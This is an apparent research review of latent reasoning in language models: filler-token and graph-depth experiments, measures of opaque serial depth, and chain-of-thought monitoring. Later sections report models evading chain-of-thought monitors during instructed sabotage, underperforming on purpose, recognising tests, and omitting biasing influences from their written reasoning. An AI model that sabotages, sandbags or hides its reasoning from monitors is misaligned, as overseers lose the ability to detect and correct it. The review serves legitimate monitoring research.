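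Greenblatt asked for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. He then asked which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is 76 + 6 = 82, or lead. This question adds a lookup that depends on the sum, and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without.

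Larger sets of questions gave the same pattern:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two recalled numbers, then name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 saw each question five times in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro was given filler that counted to 300. The harder set did not use atomic numbers as starting facts, but this probably explains little of the drop, because questions in the easier set that added an atomic number to an age were about as hard as the rest.

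Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding *N* facts than at chaining *N* hops, although the difference was smaller than he had expected.

Models also make different kinds of mistakes on sums than on chains. On sums of six facts, 75% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were within 10 of the correct total, when the median total was 288. We would expect near misses if the model recalls most of the numbers and gets one slightly wrong, or combines rough values. A wrong step in a chain doesn't lead to a near miss in the same way. If the model picks the wrong state, for example, that state's flower is no closer to the right answer than any other wrong flower. Gemini's totals for three and four facts also tended to be too low, and Greenblatt suggests that it sometimes skipped a number.

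### Filler tokens as a dose test

If a model uses filler positions to compute, accuracy should rise with filler length and then level off. If the filler is only a cue that changes how the model responds, a short filler should work as well as a long one. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) varied the filler length on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. He assembled a new set because Opus 4.5 solved easy and hard problems from well-known competitions equally often, a sign of memorisation.

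The models had to reply with a number straight away:

| Filler counts up to | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4 | Haiku 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 37.0% | 9.7% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 41.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 43.1% | 9.2% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 44.0% | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 41.2% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 50.2% | 40.6% | 9.5% |

Opus 4.5's rise from 45% to 51% is far too large to be chance, because the same problems appear in every row. The shape of the curve leaves the cause less clear. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came with the shortest filler, which is equally consistent with the filler acting as a cue and with it allowing extra computation with diminishing returns. The smaller gains as the filler grew from 30 to 300 favour extra computation, but they are only a couple of points.

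The content of the filler mattered little for Opus 4.5 on these problems. Rows of dots gave 50%, while 300 words of placeholder Latin and printing the problem five times each gave 51%. Repetition may also help because the model processes the start of the second copy with the whole problem already in its context.

Adding more text can also hurt performance. Opus 4 lost about half its gain when given the largest amounts of added text. On generated arithmetic, filler counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%. In the two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models*, 500 tokens of background text removed most of the largest models' advantage over guessing.

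*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026) reports a wider test, in which 13 models were given filler on synthetic tasks such as four-digit multiplication and sums with five to seven nested operations. Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points. When the filler was a count to 100, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on the nested sums and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. None of the seven open-weight models gained more than 1.5 points on the sums, though four gained between 3 and 7 points on multiplication.

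The largest rise in their results, 30 points for Opus 4.6, is the least reliable. The researchers could not write the start of that model's reply, and they warn that its scores may come from a selected set of answers. The error margins suggest that its score with filler is based on less than a tenth as many answers as Opus 4.5's. The same warning applies to GPT-5.5, which scored 99.8% on the nested sums without filler, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2.

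Baherwani and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, Fibonacci numbers and random tokens. In Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication performance most with no worked examples in the prompt improved it most with five or ten. The filler tokens' own representations and the text before them must therefore affect what the model does, since filler that served only as blank working space would not produce this reversal.

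The researchers' most important control blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. Qwen3-235B still did better with filler on multiplication with no worked examples. The filler positions had no access to the question, so the benefit could not have come from processing it there. The researchers suggest that filler may change how attention spreads over the prompt, or shift the answer to a more favourable position.

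Higher accuracy with filler is therefore weak evidence of extra reasoning unless another test connects the filler to the question. Brauer and colleagues ran such a test on DeepSeek V3 by copying the information stored at the filler dots from one question into another. Filler seems to help in more than one way, and the mix may vary between models and tasks.

### Tracing a path through a graph

To answer a question that chains facts together, a model must both recall each fact and have enough layers left to use it. A puzzle with all its information in the prompt removes the need for recall. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, April 2026) used star graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead out from one central point. The prompt lists the links and names the point at the end of one path, and the model must immediately name the first point on that path.

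All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to work out which one leads to the named end. Longer paths need more steps, while adding paths makes the graph wider but not deeper.

| Model and condition | Longest path solved above chance |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one path length | 5 steps |
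| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Best fine-tuned models, tested on longer paths than in training | 8 steps |
| Models trained to write out their reasoning | 20 steps, the longest tried |

These limits are based on a lenient test, since a model passed if it did detectably better than chance, even by a small margin, for any one of five numbers of paths. The figure for GPT-5.4 is a lower bound because the researchers could not fine-tune it.

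The length of the paths was a much bigger obstacle than their number. Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B solved graphs with ten paths of three points each (31 points in all) but failed on graphs with two paths of four points each (only nine in all). We would expect this if the layers can process many links at once but can follow only a short chain.

On paths longer than those it was trained on, 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were later points on the correct path. The model had apparently traced the path back from the end but stopped before reaching the start. Models that had never learned the task instead guessed among the first points of all the paths.

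The number of layers cannot fully explain the ceiling. Models trained only on six-step paths stayed at chance, while those trained on five-step paths could solve some with six, seven or eight steps. The models had enough layers for the longer computation, but did not learn it when training gave credit only for a correct final answer. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, November 2026) reports training models to reason several times deeper than the star-graph result without showing it in their visible reasoning.

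The number of layers needed for each step along the path also need not be fixed. Because every link is in the prompt, a model could join neighbouring links in parallel, then join the resulting pairs, and cover eight links in three rounds. The attention patterns in the smallest transformer suggest that it traced the path backwards instead. Joining links in parallel is harder when the chain consists of recalled facts, because the model would have to retrieve the second fact for every possible result of the first.

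### Measuring the depth of a forward pass

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation between interpretable outputs. It measures how much serial work a model's architecture allows, whereas tests of ability show how many steps a model managed on one task. In March 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* proposed counting simple operations with at most two inputs each, rather than layers, because researchers can disagree about what makes up a layer. A unit that multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple function has a depth of four: one for the multiplications, two for the additions and one for the function.

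By this count, Google's Gemma 3 models have depths of at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The formula for the smaller model is

depth ≤ 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. If filler makes a text eight times longer, from 100 tokens to 800, the bound rises by only 24 operations, or about half a percent. The model does roughly eight times as much computation in total, nearly all of it in parallel.

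Thousands of operations may amount to fewer reasoning steps, because recalling one fact takes many operations and a model may use its layers inefficiently. The figures are also upper bounds, because a shallower calculation might produce the same outputs.

The result depends heavily on which outputs count as interpretable. In their November 2026 variant, Sheffield and colleagues count written tokens as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material people can understand. This holds as long as developers don't later add new kinds of output or retrain the model to treat the tokens as another type of data. Researchers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, but a chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still counts as interpretable.

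No open-weight model that writes a chain of thought exceeded 17,000 on the researchers' measure, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, so even doubling it through looping would match years of ordinary growth. Astra may have gained depth this way. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the company's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. That would fit Astra's longer chains of facts, but better training could also explain them.

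The measure can give misleadingly high scores. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition, because most of the model's extra depth comes from a long series of operations that do very little computation.

DiffusionGemma, a Google model that does not write one token after another, shows how much can depend on the choice of interpretable outputs. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it is considering. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, estimated its depth under both assumptions:

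| Model | Estimated depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it adapts | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. All three estimates come from an automatic calculator that overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% compared with hand calculations. That overestimate may be why Gemma 4 appears to exceed the 17,000 limit, though the two methods also count operations differently.

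To test whether the states are readable, Engels and colleagues rebuilt each blended list using only information about the eight most probable tokens. The model's scores on coding, maths and science tests did not fall. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked equally well, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby. The lower estimate is therefore more reasonable for this model, if the tokens have their ordinary meanings. The researchers warn that a different design, or much heavier training on outcomes alone, could make such states far harder to read.

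## What can error patterns tell someone monitoring a model?

Because models can take only a limited number of reasoning steps without writing them down, AI companies look for misbehaviour by reading what their models write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious or harmful interactions. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

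### Why a model might have to show its reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal bad intentions. The first is necessity, since a model has to use the text to work through a long enough series of dependent steps. They think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its own weights to another computer, would probably take that much planning. The second is propensity, since models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, including remarks such as "Let's hack". Necessity is the stronger reason, because a model could stop writing out reasoning when it doesn't need to but would still need the text for hard tasks.

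Latent reasoning weakens the argument from necessity, because as a model gets better at taking steps internally, it needs to write them out for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer. Even when Astra was free to reason in writing, its chains of thought were shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often nearly empty. This accounted for most of the drop in what a monitor could learn from them.

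A few hidden steps may not be enough for a complicated plan. Recalling four or five facts in a chain is far simpler than disabling a company's monitoring, which would require the model to explore unfamiliar systems and react to what happens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* argues that, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, computations with few serial steps cannot solve planning problems in general, however much they do in parallel. The argument concerns problems of growing size, so it doesn't establish a limit on the plans a particular model could work out in its hidden steps. In OpenAI's more direct tests, Astra did not seem able to hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task needed a chain of thought.

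Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reply doesn't cover harmful acts that need little planning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems while doing a coding task. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only the chain of thought, particularly when the prompt explained how to sabotage the systems. A sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly every case.

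A model can also carry out a small hidden step while doing a visible task. Baherwani and colleagues found that, with filler tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 met a hidden arithmetic condition without becoming less accurate on its main task. They do not claim that this would evade a monitor in a realistic case. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for ways to test which dangerous things a model can do without any chain of thought.

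### Necessary reasoning can still omit an influence

Even when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B medical cases to sort into ten thyroid conditions. They counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They then removed one sentence from a case, such as the one giving the patient's sex, and compared the model's answers over 1,000 chains of thought generated with the sentence in the case and 1,000 generated without it.

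If *p*₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the sentence and *p*₀ the share without it, then the sentence must have influenced at least

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the correct diagnoses. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, the sentence influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. This assumes that adding the sentence does not make the model more likely to reach the diagnosis by routes that don't use it.

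When removing the sentence lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either as a reason.

When the researchers added the sentence only once the model had settled on an answer, it had about 7% of its full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which changed even though the cause of the change did not appear in it. The experiments used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so they do not show how often a larger model would omit a harmful motive from its reasoning.

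Training can make chains of thought more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that made their outputs easier to predict. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which made it harder to monitor. Their method then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions, as rated by another model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. This might not fix the problem in the thyroid cases, because a reader could predict the diagnosis perfectly from a chain of thought that doesn't mention that the patient's sex affected it.

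### What the answers alone can show

Error patterns provide a check that does not depend on the model's account of its own reasoning. A tester only has to choose questions and record answers. This is useful to outside evaluators, who often have no access to a model's hidden states or full chain of thought. Davies and Bearman explain that companies may withhold the chain of thought because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, used GPT-5.5 for comparison when it tested Astra because it could not see the chain of thought of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

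Suppose a model approves fewer loan applications the further the applicant lives from a city, but its written reasons mention only income and debt. Distance from the city, or something related to it, probably influenced the decisions. To find out which, a tester can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the address. If the decisions differ consistently, the address is influencing them.

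A distance effect for recalled values, such as river lengths, is weaker evidence because a tester can't change a river's length while keeping its fame the same. Pairs with close values might also all share some other feature that makes them hard.

Outsiders can find an influence on a model's answers from inputs and outputs alone, but they need to read the model's reasoning to show that it leaves the influence out. A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute because it may omit a factor that the full text mentions. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the full chain of thought and details of the model's architecture.

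### Contradictory answers with plausible reasons

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unstated influences on models' answers to comparison questions. The study used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as film release dates and the locations of places. The questions in each pair differed only in the order of the items, as in "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", so one answer had to be yes and the other no. Fifteen leading models answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

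One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In a larger sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat. One response explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. One of these argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these responses might find its argument plausible.

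The researchers flagged a pair if at least 15 of the 20 answers were the same and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. If a model guessed every answer at random, about 4% of pairs would have 15 or more identical answers, and the errors would match a given lean in about half of those. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 reasoning tokens had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs).

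Some pairs were probably flagged by chance. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 responses per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

The results suggest that a bias towards yes or no influenced some answers, although the models gave other reasons. The researchers had chosen items with close values, where a small bias could easily determine the answer.

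Another possibility is that changing the order of the items changed which facts the model recalled. For example, models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film. In the median model, 52% of flagged pairs had inconsistent facts but no change in the type of argument, so differences in recall might explain them. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same but the type of argument changed, which differences in recall cannot explain. Probes also detected signs of the lean in the hidden states before the reasoning began. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

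OpenAI found a similar pattern when it tested Astra on Patient Opinion, a set of health questions. Changing the prompt shifted the model's answers overall, but the rationale in its chain of thought appeared to be independent of the change.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a tester expects a model to be right on 90% of comparisons between distant values and 75% of comparisons between close ones. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately

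*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. Here,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 97.

The tester therefore needs about 97 questions with distant values and 97 with close ones. The questions must be independent, so rewordings of the same question don't count separately, and pairs that share a river are not fully independent.

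Detecting smaller effects takes many more questions. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 97% takes about 765 questions per group to detect, which is one reason strong models with accuracy near 100% are hard to test. Testing many possible influences also increases the number of questions needed. If a tester tries 50 influences and divides a 5% risk of a false alarm equally among the tests, each test needs about 210 questions per group to detect a fall from 90% to 75%.

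Even a clear result only describes how the model tends to behave and can't explain any single output. In the example, 25 of every 100 answers on close pairs are wrong. If ten of these would have been wrong at any distance, closeness accounts for the other 15, but there is no way to tell which 15. Bürger and colleagues likewise apply their results to sets of chains of thought rather than individual ones. A monitor that must decide whether to stop a particular action therefore can't rely on an error curve.

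If a model always gives the same response to the same prompt, a tester can learn more about a single answer by changing one detail of the input and rerunning it. But the tester still has to know which detail to change.

### Where these tests can mislead

A tester can find only the influences they think to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly automated the search for influences. A language model read 30 examples of a task and suggested factors that might affect the tested model's decisions. The software then created two versions of each input, one with the factor and one without, and looked for factors that consistently changed the decisions but that the chain of thought rarely gave as a reason.

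On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model gave religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. Across hiring, loan and admissions decisions, the method also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as the formality of the writing. It can only find factors that the language model can suggest from the examples. If a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger, the method will miss this unless someone thinks to include the trigger.

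A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In 41% to 51% of samples from Apollo Research's tests, at the two effort levels reported, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Those figures omit any awareness that Astra did not write down. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour strong evidence about the model's alignment. Hundreds of similar comparison questions would be easy to recognise as a test. Astra can also underperform on purpose when asked and evade monitors designed to detect this. A model that can choose its mistakes could change its error pattern.

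Tests that tell a model to hide something can overestimate how much a monitor will catch in ordinary use. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared casual hints in the prompt with direct instructions to follow a hint and conceal it. The casual hints still changed the models' behaviour, but detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four settings. When the prompt also contained instructions like those a developer might add to reduce bias, detection fell to as low as 5%, though the hints still influenced the models.

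A model may be reasoning internally even if its errors don't show the expected pattern. It may recall the values too accurately to make mistakes, or the tester may have varied the wrong quantity. Finding a distance effect for river lengths, for example, may suggest that a model can compare values without writing them down, but it isn't evidence that the model plans anything harmful.

### Error tests and probes

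A probe may find an influence in a model's hidden states that the text does not mention. This matters most for models that replace written reasoning with reasoning in hidden states, since a monitor has no chain of thought to read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) found in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* that such models are not always harder to monitor.

The researchers compared four versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered directly, and two used different forms of latent chain of thought. The researchers added hints such as "I think the answer is 1020" and trained the models further to rely on these hints. The hints were always correct, so a monitor could not detect reliance just by noticing a wrong answer. They counted a model as relying on a hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint but a different answer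 without it. Each monitor saw only the response to the prompt with the hint.

Each monitor's score is how often it ranked a random response that relied on the hint higher than a random one that did not. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. On a new set of maths problems, probes scored 0.85 to 0.91 across the four versions. A trained text monitor scored 0.89 on the version that wrote out its reasoning. It did well because the answer contradicted the last step of the written working in 79% of responses that relied on the hint, but in only 4% of the others.

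Written reasoning was less helpful to the text monitor on everyday questions with several plausible justifications. A model could follow the hint and still write a reasonable explanation, so the monitor did no better with the reasoning than without it.

On a new set of everyday questions, the probe scored 0.88 for the version that answered directly and 0.76 for the one that wrote out its reasoning. It scored 0.74 and 0.53 for the two latent versions, and 0.53 is close to chance. The encouraging result for latent reasoning did not hold for every kind of question. The study also used only one small base model and one type of hint, which the models were trained to rely on. A larger model that picks up a harmful habit on its own could be easier or harder to monitor.

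| | Error tests | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Hidden states |
| What they assess | Habits across many answers | Individual responses |
| What the tester must supply | A suspected influence and enough questions | Usually, labelled examples of the behaviour |
| Main risks | Other factors vary with the one tested, or the model makes too few errors | The model does not use the information found, or the probe fails on new kinds of question |

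The two methods can also be combined. Ferreira and colleagues labelled the responses by comparing each model's answers with and without the hint, which required only inputs and outputs. They then used the labels to train probes that could assess a new response without repeating the comparison. If an outside evaluator found that applicants' religion influenced a model's loan decisions, a developer could train a probe in the same way to check individual decisions for that influence.
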